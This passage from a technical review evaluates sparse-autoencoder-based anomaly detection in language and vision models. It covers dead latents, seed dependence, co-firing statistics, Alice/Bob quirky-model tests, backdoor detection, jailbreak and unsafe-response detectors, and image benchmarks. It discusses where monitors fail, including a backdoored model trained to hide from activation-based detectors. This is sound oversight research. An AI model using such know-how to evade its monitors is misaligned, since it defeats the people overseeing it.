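In a 2024 LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Their GPT-2 dictionaries had between 768 and 49,152 latents. As the dictionaries grew, the number of latents active per token levelled off at around 30, so latents in the largest dictionary fired on about 0.06% of tokens on average. But a small subset of latents fired on very many tokens.

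Dead latents are at the other extreme. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a dictionary of 20,480 latents for GPT-2 Large on web text and found only two dead ones. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The lay summary of their paper gives a range of 50% to 95% for many networks, especially in biology and vision. That range doesn't describe language models, since Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for each language model they tried.

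They trace most of these deaths to a few entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant on all inputs. When training starts, the biases are zero, so the pre-activation of latent $i$ is the product of its encoder weights $w_i$ and the activations $x$. With $\mu$ as the mean activation vector, it splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one entry of $x$ is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that entry starts at about 10 on every input and always ends up above zero, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 starts at about −10 and never does.

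Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each entry. When $\gamma$ is large, the share of latents that are dead at the start of training in a top-k SAE with $m$ latents is about

$$\Phi\!\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is 4.26 for a check of 100,000 inputs. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the formula predicts that 98% of latents are initially dead, which matches what the researchers measured. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ and the share of initially dead latents had a rank correlation of 0.89.

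Training revives some of these latents, but when $\gamma$ is high, 75% to 90% remain dead even after two million steps. Subtracting the mean activation before training works much better, and cut the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. Even then, some latents stay dead in a few layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, because those layers' activations vary in only a few directions.

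Latents that always fire are as much of a problem for an anomaly score as dead ones. If nearly the same latents fire on every input, firing rates and pair counts contain almost no information. Dead latents are unlikely to help either, because an anomaly could activate a latent with a permanently negative pre-activation only by changing the entries that are otherwise constant. Anyone building a detector for a vision or protein model would therefore benefit from checking $\gamma$ first.

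### The same data with a different seed

Even a dictionary without dead latents is one of many the same training data could have produced. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the partners' directions as similar as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

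Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents when trained with different seeds. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, each trained with a different seed, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents with no counterpart in the other dictionaries tended to fire least often, and those with a counterpart in all eight tended to fire most often. The pattern is less clear in between, because many unshared latents fire more often than the average shared one. Unshared latents can still be meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its firing well. The most similar latent in another dictionary responds to single characters inside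 longer words.

A rarity score may therefore depend on the seed. In one dictionary, a token might activate a latent with a rate of 0.00001. That latent adds 11.5 nats to the sum and stands out as the maximum. A dictionary without that latent might represent the same content with two latents, each with a rate of 0.01. Together they add 9.2 nats, but neither is unusual on its own, so a detector that uses the maximum misses the token. Paulo and Belrose compared latents, not anomaly scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

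One could measure how much anomaly scores vary between dictionaries by training, say, five SAEs with different seeds and scoring the same inputs with each. The scores need standardizing on held-out clean inputs to put them on the same scale. If the rankings differ a lot between dictionaries, averaging the five scores should improve detection, provided that the differences are mostly noise. Suppose scores are normally distributed and anomalies score one standard deviation higher than clean inputs in every dictionary. Each dictionary alone then has an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores of any two dictionaries have a correlation of 0.5 within each group of inputs, the average of five has an AUROC of 0.82. With a correlation of 0.9, it is only 0.77, so the other four SAEs add little.

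Averaging could also hurt detection. If only one dictionary in five has a latent for the anomaly, the other four dilute its score. Taking the highest of the five scores would keep the signal but give each clean input five chances to trigger a false alarm.

Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between dictionaries was higher with fewer latents, a smaller $k$ and longer training. It was also higher for SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of the latent values than for top-k SAEs. These settings may have drawbacks, since a smaller dictionary has fewer latents for rare things.

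Bhalla and colleagues suggest a more benign explanation for some of the differences. If a concept such as temperature is continuous, a dictionary has to divide it among several latents, and it can do so in many equally good ways. Two dictionaries might then differ in which latents fire, even though the same pairs of inputs have similar codes in both. In that case, distances between codes would vary less with the seed than rarity scores do. One could test this on the same five SAEs.

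### What counts as firing

Firing rates also depend on the rule for when a latent is active. Levinson's SAEs use BatchTopK, a variant of the top-k rule that selects latents across a whole batch of tokens. It keeps an average of $k$ latents per token, so any one token can have more or fewer.

For example, in a batch of two tokens with $k = 2$, the four largest pre-activations survive. Suppose the first token has pre-activations of 3.0, 1.1 and 0.8. If the second token's are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, all three of the first token's latents fire. If they are 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, only one does. The first token is the same in both cases, but its anomaly score would change depending on the other token in the batch.

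To get reproducible counts, Levinson gave each latent a fixed threshold, so that whether it fired depended only on the token itself. He used 5 million tokens to choose each threshold so that the latent's pre-activation exceeded it about as often as the latent fired under BatchTopK. He then counted firings on 35 million new tokens.

The method suits anomaly detection because it applies the same rule to trusted and new inputs, whatever the batch. However, thresholds for rare latents are imprecise because they are based on few values. A latent with a rate of 0.000001 fires only about five times in 5 million tokens. L0 also varies from token to token, so a sum of surprisals needs the correction for L0.

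Clarke and colleagues instead used a single threshold in GPT-2 Small, counting a latent as active only if its value was above 1.5, to reduce noise. This discards weak firings, so the resulting rates aren't comparable with rates that count every value above zero.

### How often pairs fire together

Levinson used his fixed thresholds to compute the phi coefficient for all 209 million pairs in his dictionary. The coefficient was negative for 75.7% of pairs, with a median of about −0.0005. A small number of pairs had much higher values, up to about 0.13, which pulled the mean slightly above zero.

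The median is hard to interpret because phi depends so much on firing rates. For two latents with the dictionary's mean rate of 0.3%, it corresponds to a lift of 0.84. For two latents with a rate of 0.05%, the same value would mean they never fire together. Levinson attributes the negative values to sparsity, since few latents can be active at once, but the limit of 64 active latents barely lowers lift. Most of the shortfall at the mean rate must therefore have another cause. A likely cause is that different latents belong to different topics.

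A lift slightly below 1 is therefore normal. The gamma distribution used for the shrunken lift at least has the right general shape, with most pairs below 1 and a long tail above it.

Across four SAEs that Levinson trained independently, the average size of phi was 0.00215 and varied by only about 0.5%. The overall amount of co-firing therefore seems stable even if individual latents aren't, but an average over 209 million pairs could hide large differences between particular pairs.

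Clarke and colleagues compared how often pairs of latents fired together with how often they would if latents fired independently. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, and some much more often. They then linked latents that often fired together and removed the weaker links until no group had more than 200 members. Most latents ended up with no links.

The groups became fewer and smaller as the dictionaries grew, which the researchers take as a sign that latents in large dictionaries are more independent. But part of the decline may come from a lack of data. In their largest GPT-2 dictionary, two latents that each fire at the mean rate should fire together by chance less than once in 2 million tokens, the reported sample size, so dependence between them would be hard to detect.

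Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, give a measured example of how unequal pair counts can be. Their two dictionaries are an SAE that reads the input of an MLP, a component within each layer of a language model, and an SAE that reads the MLP's output. A pair consists of one latent from each dictionary and is counted each time both are active on the same token. The table gives the counts per pair for the first 10,000 documents of C4, a collection of web text.

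| Pythia model | Median count | Mean count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, layer 3 | 3 | 179 | 5,850 |
| 160M, layer 7 | 2 | 63 | 2,290 |
| 410M, layer 15 | 6 | 119 | 2,150 |

The mean co-firing count is 20 to 60 times the median, so a few pairs account for most of the co-firings. These statistics cover only pairs that fired together at least once, so including the rest would lower the median further. In the model with a mean of 179, half of the observed pairs have a count of 3 or less, so the mean overstates how much data is available to estimate lift for a typical pair.

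Farnik and colleagues report the number of documents but not of tokens, so these counts can't be converted into rates. Pairs within a single dictionary may also be less skewed. An input latent and an output latent can represent nearly the same thing before and after the MLP, and so fire together almost every time. In one such pair in the 410M model, both latents respond to the text just before "'t" in words such as "didn't".

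### Why latents fire together

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two causes of co-firing. Some latents fire together because they jointly represent one continuous concept. Others fire together because their concepts occur together in the data, as ovens and teaspoons do in recipes.

The first cause leads to low lift when each latent covers its own range of values. But a small group of latents might instead jointly represent every value and always fire together, in which case lift would not be low. In SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found a mixture, with many partly redundant latents whose ranges overlap. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, each firing on one year in ten, as well as latents for the decade.

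This way of representing years creates new but harmless pairs. If the trusted set doesn't mention 1847, a text about that year may activate a latent for years ending in 7 and a latent for the 1840s together for the first time. Both latents may be common, so the pair could have a high expected count and a high anomaly score.

Clarke and colleagues also found that in Gemma 2 2B, latents for "some of" and "all of" fire together on phrases with meanings in between, such as "many of", and their relative strength shifts with the meaning. Other latents represent different senses of a word and fire together when the sense is unclear. One example in GPT-2 Small is "how", which has different senses in "how are you?" and "how tough this is". A score based on rare pairs might therefore flag ambiguous phrasing, which is usually harmless.

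Pairwise maximum-entropy models partly separate the two kinds of co-firing, because they discount links that other latents explain. But if the dictionary has no latent for recipes, the coupling between the oven and teaspoon latents will still reflect their shared cause.

Some co-firing also has a purely technical cause. Clarke and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, the marker at the start of each text activated many of the same latents every time, which dominated the co-firing counts. They excluded such special tokens, and a detector should exclude them from both its trusted set and new inputs.

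### A benchmark with known features

In a real model, nobody knows which features are present, so it is hard to tell whether an odd code reflects an odd input or an error by the SAE. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem by using artificial activations. Each activation is the sum of, on average, 34 directions from a known set of 16,384. The firing rates of the directions in this set range from 0.05% to 40%.

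In its hierarchies, a child feature can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. There are 2,688 parents with four children each, which gives 16,128 pairs of siblings that never fire together. To test co-activation scores on the kind of anomaly that the surprisal score misses, a researcher could activate two siblings at once while keeping the firing rates of the active features typical.

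Data would not be a limit, because the software generates hundreds of thousands of samples per second and so can produce 100 million clean samples in minutes. In that many samples, even two of the rarest features would be expected to fire together 25 times if they were independent. Running the same score on the true features and on an SAE's codes would also show how much the SAE's errors hurt detection.

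The same set-up could help answer other questions from the earlier sections. Replacing one common feature with a very rare one, or many with slightly rarer ones, would allow a fair comparison of the sum, the maximum and higher criticism. Adding a direction that is not among the 16,384 would test Steiner's objection, since the SAE could not have learned a latent for it. Because the true features stay fixed, one could also check whether averaging over seeds recovers rare features that individual dictionaries miss.

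SAE errors are likely to matter. The benchmark matches each latent to its closest true feature and uses the F1 score to measure how well the latent's firing predicts the feature's. F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. The best SAE reached about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Raising L0 made SAEs detect more appearances but also fire wrongly more often. A rare latent that fires wrongly on a clean input can cause a false alarm.

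The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small. It therefore has to mix several features in one latent. If it merges two features that often occur together, their co-firing disappears from the pair counts.

The standard settings are less suitable for testing the novelty count. The rarest features fire once in 2,000 samples, so with 10,000 trusted samples, each has less than a 1% chance of never appearing. A researcher would have to lower the firing rates or use a smaller trusted set. The rates and correlations are also guesses, because nobody knows the right values for a real model. The benchmark has no continuous concepts, but Bhalla and colleagues built a smaller synthetic test with circles, spheres and other curved shapes that could fill that gap.

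The two tests could show which scores detect an odd combination of features. Neither includes a language model that acts on the activations, so they could not show whether a misbehaving model produces such a combination.

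## Controlled tests on language models trained to behave in two ways

To test whether misbehaviour shows up in a model's codes, researchers need a model that misbehaves on inputs they choose. Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. On arithmetic, scores from SAE codes separated the two behaviours almost perfectly. On the other tasks, the scores did no better than chance, although on some of those the model never learned a second behaviour to detect.

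### Prompts, names and tasks

The set-up comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), where the only names are Alice, for correct answers, and Bob, for answers that follow a faulty rule of thumb. The researchers also tested an early anomaly detector. They trained a probe on each layer, joined the probes' outputs into one vector per prompt, and fitted a Gaussian to the vectors for Alice's easy questions. They then tested how well the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

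With only two names, a detector can succeed just by checking whether the prompt mentions Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted prompts contain four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contain the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. The language model was fine-tuned on all the names, so the test names are new only to the detector. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection with raw activations harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

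The trusted questions come from the easiest quarter of each task and the test questions from the hardest quarter. The results cover ten tasks, five of them arithmetic. The other five are about which hemisphere a city is in, how large its population is, whether a text is positive, whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI), and whether an answer to a science question is right (SciQ).

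Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B separately on each task and stopped when the loss on held-out questions was lowest. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to treat Bob-like names differently. On some tasks, the held-out loss rose before they had learned to treat those names differently.

### The dictionaries

The SAE tests cover only Llama, at layers 23 and 29 of 32, with top-k dictionaries trained before the fine-tuning. Johnston and colleagues don't name the dictionaries, but they probably used EleutherAI's public set, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, which covers the same two layers. EleutherAI trained it on about 8.5 billion tokens. The layer-29 dictionary has about 262,000 latents, 16 times as many as the example dictionary, according to *29-ELEUTHER_GP-RES-262K* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. The training method lets users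 choose $k$ afterwards, so the public files don't show how many latents were active in the experiment.

### Average results

The table gives the average AUROC on Llama for the two SAE scores and for two scores on raw activations. Neither SAE score uses pairs of latents or neighbouring codes. The last two columns split the test questions by whether Alice's and Bob's answers agree.

| Score | All questions | Answers agree | Answers disagree |
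|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty count, SAE codes | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.715 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis, SAE codes | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.689 |
| Mahalanobis, raw activations | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| LOF, raw activations | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |

Questions where the answers disagree matter most in practice, because Bob's rule gives a wrong answer there. Both SAE scores did slightly worse on these than on questions where the rule happens to give the right answer, so the detectors seem to respond to the Bob-like context and not specifically to the error. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work this way, since a right answer for the wrong reason is also an anomaly, but these results don't show how much of the signal comes from the name alone.

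Both the averages and the results for individual tasks suggest that the SAE adds nothing. LOF on raw activations has the best average of the four methods, but the results for individual tasks don't support ranking it first.

### Results by task

These figures combine the scores from all the layers tested. The last column shows whether Llama learned the second behaviour.

| Task | Novelty count | Diagonal Mahalanobis | Raw Mahalanobis | Raw LOF | Learned? |
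|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 | yes |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 | yes |
| Modular addition | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.964 | 1.000 | yes |
| Population | 0.481 | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.581 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.454 | 0.432 | 0.541 | 0.488 | yes |
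| Hemisphere | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.517 | 0.583 | no |
| NLI | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.532 | 0.558 | no |
| SciQ | 0.455 | 0.393 | 0.365 | 0.572 | no |

The novelty count averages 0.997 on arithmetic and 0.477 on the other tasks, so its overall average of 0.737 does not reflect its performance on any of them. LOF is the weakest of the four methods on arithmetic and leads overall only because it scores 0.56 on the non-arithmetic tasks, where the others score between 0.46 and 0.49.

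The last column uses a test from EleutherAI's project update. On questions where the two answers differ, the model should prefer Alice's answer when the prompt has an Alice-like name and Bob's when it has a Bob-like name. On hemisphere, NLI and SciQ, Llama lacked at least one of these preferences. There was hardly any second behaviour to detect on hemisphere, so the AUROC of 0.50 there is not a failure of the detector.

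Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their averages for Llama match the means over all ten tasks. Without the three tasks, LOF loses its lead and the four averages are nearly equal, at 0.846 for the novelty count, 0.843 for the diagonal distance, 0.857 for the raw Mahalanobis distance and 0.843 for LOF.

Two real failures remain. One of them, population, has flawed data, because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice-like questions and none of the hard ones. A correct answer in the test set is therefore unlike anything in the trusted set, while a wrong answer of "true" looks familiar. SciQ has nearly the same problem, which may be why most scores there are below 0.5. Detection is still possible despite the imbalance, since LOF on Mistral's raw activations reached 0.987 on population.

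The failure on sentiment is more worrying because the novelty count scored 0.454 even though Llama learned the second behaviour and the labels were not badly unbalanced. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's output would change if one replaced the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Johnston and colleagues used it to estimate how easily such replacements could mislead a probe that predicts the model's answers. LOF on these estimates did better on sentiment, scoring 0.741. The estimates are also closer to what Christiano had in mind, since they concern what causes an answer and not just what is active.

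Another weakness of the comparison between SAE codes and raw activations is that the SAE scores come from two late layers, while the raw scores also cover earlier ones, such as layer 10. On the arithmetic tasks, the average single-layer AUROC is 0.989 for the novelty count and 0.913 for the raw Mahalanobis distance. Combining the layers, as in the table, removes this gap. For LOF on Llama, the average over layers and the combined figure are identical on all ten tasks, which suggests that there was only one value per task.

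AUROC only compares test prompts with each other, so even when it is near 1, a threshold set on the easy trusted prompts could flag most of the harmless hard ones.

EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave anomaly detection a lower priority, mainly because a model can develop an important second behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

### What the correlation of 0.99 means

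Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the AUROCs of the novelty count and those of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, where each point is one task at one layer. They take this as a sign that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. But the correlation only shows that the two scores succeed on the same tasks, which is a much weaker finding than that they flag the same prompts.

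Suppose a test set has ten anomalies. One score ranks the first five above all normal prompts and places the other five at random among them. A second score does the same with the two groups swapped. Both have an expected AUROC of 0.75, but they reliably catch different anomalies. If this pattern held to varying degrees across many tasks, the two scores' AUROCs could still be perfectly correlated.

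The tasks also form two widely separated groups, which makes a high correlation almost inevitable. The correlation between these two scores is again 0.99 over the ten tasks in the table, but only 0.47 over the five non-arithmetic tasks, and five points are too few for a reliable estimate.

The raw Mahalanobis distance had a lower correlation, 0.60, with an attribution-based LOF score. The attribution scores were worse overall but sometimes did modestly better than guessing where activation scores failed completely. But simply joining activations and attributions into one set of features did not improve detection.

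### Distance between the two groups

The best predictor of success was how far apart the model's activations were for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues measured this by

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the two means are those of the test activations for each group and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits its lower average for the raw Mahalanobis distance, 0.741 against 0.816.

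A simplified calculation shows why the transition might occur there. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries. Suppose these entries are independent with variance 1 and the Alice-like prompts are centred on the trusted mean. If $S$ is 0.01, the squared distance between the group means is about 41, so the means are 6.4 standard deviations apart. A probe trained on labelled examples could find the direction between the means and separate the groups almost perfectly.

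The Mahalanobis distance isn't given such a direction, so it sums the squared deviations in all 4,096 directions. For Alice-like prompts, this sum averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of 91. Bob-like prompts score only 41 higher, less than half a standard deviation, so the AUROC is only 0.63. If $S$ is 0.1, they score about 410 higher and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations have correlated entries with very unequal variances, so the close match with the measured range may be partly luck.

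Nearly any score works when the means are far apart, so the arithmetic tasks can't show which is best. If the means are close, the information may still be present but obscured by thousands of irrelevant directions. A sparse score could then help if the difference were concentrated in a few latents that are otherwise quiet. The novelty count failed on sentiment, which suggests that the difference there wasn't concentrated this way, at least not in latents of the base dictionary that never fired on the trusted set. Tasks with $S$ between 0.01 and 0.1 would allow a better comparison. Computing $S$ requires labelled anomalies, so users can't rely on it to predict that a detector will fail.

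Results on backdoors are similar. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared SAEs trained on differences in activations with crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for two models. On a measure of how well a feature isolates the backdoor, the SAEs scored 0.40 and the crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. Kumar attributes this to the backdoor shifting activations in some direction instead of activating sparse features. If that is generally true, a score that relies on backdoors activating distinctive latents is poorly suited to detecting them. But Kumar measured how well features match a known backdoor, which is easier than detecting an unknown one from clean data.

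*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on backdoored language models, but none of the detectors used SAE codes. With a simple trigger, scores computed on the model's activations had AUROCs above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a complex trigger that depends on context, the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance, while the paper's own attribution method was almost perfect. All the activation-based scores were worse on a third model, which was trained to hide its backdoor from detectors of this kind. SAE codes are computed from the same activations, so there is little reason to expect detectors that use them to be immune.

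### Stories with typos

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested a score much closer to the Bernoulli surprisal. They trained a small GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters on simple stories that contain practically no typos. Each character is one token, so a typo can't change how a word is split. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each layer and then put one typo into each of a certain share of the words. Their energy score is

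$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_j z_j \log\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

where $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data. The logarithm is the same weight that each active latent has in the exact Bernoulli surprisal. The difference is that Suresh and colleagues multiply it by the latent's value, so a rare latent that fires weakly adds little.

| Words with typos | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance |
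|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.815 | 0.762 |
| 80% | 0.999 | 0.982 |

This is the clearest reported advantage for a score that uses firing rates, but it is hard to tell whether the firing rates are responsible. The score also includes reconstruction error, and Suresh and colleagues don't report how well each part does alone. A text with a typo in every word also activated nearly 30% more distinct latents than the clean version. The score doesn't correct for L0, so a plain count of active latents might do as well. It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to a large model, which has seen many typos in training.

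The study also compares the scores input by input, which Johnston and colleagues' correlation does not. With typos in 20% of words, the correlation between the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance was −0.07. The two scores had fairly similar AUROCs but ranked the texts in unrelated ways, so combining them might catch more than either alone. With typos in 80% of words, the correlation rose to 0.66, probably in part because both scores then separate altered texts from clean ones almost perfectly.

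In a harder test, Suresh and colleagues tried to tell successful jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training) from unsuccessful ones. They used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, and an anomaly detector based only on the number of additional active latents classified 68% of the prompts correctly. The small difference is unsurprising because both groups are jailbreak attempts.

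### Unsafe responses

In the largest test so far, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) scored codes by their distance from clusters of trusted codes. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports the results for six language models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each input, they used one activation, from the last token of the model's response, so the detector works only after the model has answered.

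The trusted set has about 206,000 safe examples per model, including mathematics, code and general instructions. The unsafe examples come from three benchmarks of harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The trusted set also includes safe examples from these benchmarks, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing the benchmark. For each model, Chen and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on the trusted examples.

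The simpler method, FreqMask-KM, groups the trusted codes into 50 to 200 clusters. It keeps only the 25 to 400 latents that fire most often on the trusted set, so it ignores the rare latents that a novelty count relies on. The score of a new code is the sum of absolute differences, over the kept latents, between that code and the mean of the nearest cluster.

On the five larger models, the average AUROC was 0.904. On raw activations, a Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893 and a mixture of several Gaussians reached 0.903, so the SAE gave little or no advantage on average. Supervised probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99. At a 5% false-alarm rate, FreqMask-KM detected between 26% and 68% of unsafe examples, depending on the model.

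Keeping all the latents instead of only the common ones changed the AUROC by at most 0.014 on four models and lowered it by 0.119 and 0.090 on the other two, so the rare latents added mostly noise. This is evidence against relying on them, but it is not a fair test of a rarity score, because the distance gives rare latents no extra weight. A dictionary trained only on safe examples may also have no latents for unsafe content, as Steiner's objection implies.

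One variant may provide evidence about unusual combinations of latents. It keeps the latents that are most common within each cluster, rather than those most common overall, and the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. The variant therefore ignores latents that are common overall but rare in a cluster, which the original method counts. If ignoring them caused the drop, unsafe inputs activate familiar latents in unusual combinations, which is what Jenner hoped to detect. Alternatively, distances over different latents may not be comparable between clusters, which alone would lower the AUROC.

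The values of the latents also seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues ignored the values and formed the clusters only from which latents were active, the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.785 on Ministral 8B and from 0.937 to 0.860 on Llama 3 8B. The drop was much smaller on some other models. They conclude that adversarial inputs often activate the same latents as safe ones but with different strengths. Karmacharya and colleagues conjectured nearly the reverse for images. If Chen and colleagues are right, the surprisal score and pair counts would both miss these adversarial inputs.

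The reported figures are probably optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and latents by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples that someone with only clean data would not have. On Ministral, the method scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100.

Unfamiliar but harmless inputs reduced detection performance more. When Chen and colleagues added two new sources of harmless text to the test, the AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the method usually scored unsafe inputs as more normal than harmless ones. A threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar safe examples flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones.

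Chen and colleagues could fix this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, because unsafe and new harmless inputs tend to fall into different clusters. This raised the AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model. But the rescaling used labels for 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100 per model) and 1% of the new harmless ones. With the same rescaling, a mixture of Gaussians on raw activations reached AUROCs between 0.901 and 0.985.

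## Image benchmarks for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

Chen and colleagues had to cluster their trusted codes because text comes without ready-made classes. Image collections often have labelled classes, so a detector can compare a new image's code with the average code of a class. Two studies from 2026 did this, using ImageNet-1k (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) as the normal data and images from other collections as the OOD data.

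Both studies train top-k SAEs on the activations of an existing, frozen image classifier. Each image has one code per layer, so there are no token scores to combine.

### Cosine similarity to the class average

Karmacharya and colleagues call their method SAID, short for Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection. They train one SAE for each of four layers and average the codes of all training images of class $c$ at layer $l$, which gives $\mu_{c,l}$. For a new image $x$, the classifier first predicts a class $\hat c$. If $z_l$ is the image's code at layer $l$ and $L$ is the set of layers, the score is

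$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,\,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat c,\,l}\rVert}$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the image's code and the class average at each layer, averaged over the layers. A low score marks an anomaly. With 2,048 latents per layer and four bytes per number, the class averages take up about 33 megabytes, whereas a nearest-neighbour search needs 3.9 gigabytes for the final-layer features of all the training images.

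The first classifier is ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The second is ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. The table shows averages over eight sets of OOD images.

| Method | ViT-B/16: AUROC | ViT-B/16: FPR95 | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 | 26.4% | 0.896 | 30.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.894 | 35.2% | 0.740 | 57.8% |
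| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.890 | 35.8% | 0.856 | 40.3% |
| ViM | 0.893 | 36.0% | 0.893 | 29.3% |
| SHE | 0.889 | 33.9% | 0.875 | 42.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 37.1% | 0.872 | 34.1% |

All the competing methods use raw features. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance minus the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. ViM combines the features with the classifier's outputs, and SHE compares the features with their stored average for the predicted class.

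On ViT-B/16, SAID leads clearly, but mostly on easy images. About 60% of its AUROC lead over the Mahalanobis distance comes from three sets that look nothing like ImageNet photographs: handwritten digits, small greyscale pictures of clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients. Another quarter comes from a set of surface textures. On the other four sets, SAID's AUROC is only 0.008 higher on average. One of these is SSB-Hard, whose categories closely resemble those of ImageNet and on which SAID's FPR95 is still 84%.

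On ResNet-50, SAID has a slightly better AUROC than ViM but a worse FPR95. On SSB-Hard, its AUROC is 0.643, compared with 0.725 for a detector that uses only the classifier's largest raw output.

### Altered images of known classes

The eight sets test semantic shift, in which the images show classes that the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. Karmacharya and colleagues also tested covariate shift, in which familiar classes look different, using artificially corrupted photographs, photographs taken under unusual lighting and camera settings, and artistic renditions. SAID had the highest average AUROC on both classifiers, again with a smaller margin on ResNet-50.

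Whether an alarm is useful here depends on the purpose. A classifier may correctly recognize a painted dog, and then the alarm is false for anyone who only wants to catch mistakes.

Corrupted photographs are easiest to detect at early layers. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, they mostly overlap with clean photographs at the final layer, but at two earlier layers they are easier to tell apart and cluster by type of corruption. Textures are also easiest to detect at early layers, while artistic renditions and NINCO, another set with categories close to ImageNet's, are easiest at the final layer. Averaging the scores across layers worked about as well as the alternatives, which included giving later layers more weight and taking the highest or lowest score.

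### How sparse the codes need to be

Increasing the number of latents beyond 1,024 hardly affected SAID, but detection kept improving as the number of active latents, $k$, grew to about 448. That is 22% of the latents in a dictionary of 2,048, compared with 0.4% in the running example of 16,384 latents. Such a code has more than half as many non-zero values as the 768-entry ViT-B/16 activation vector it describes.

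SAID worked best with codes that are hardly sparse, which casts some doubt on the idea that sparsity itself helps detection. Karmacharya and colleagues suggest that too few active latents can't represent all the visual concepts that distinguish 1,000 classes.

### Labels for the latents

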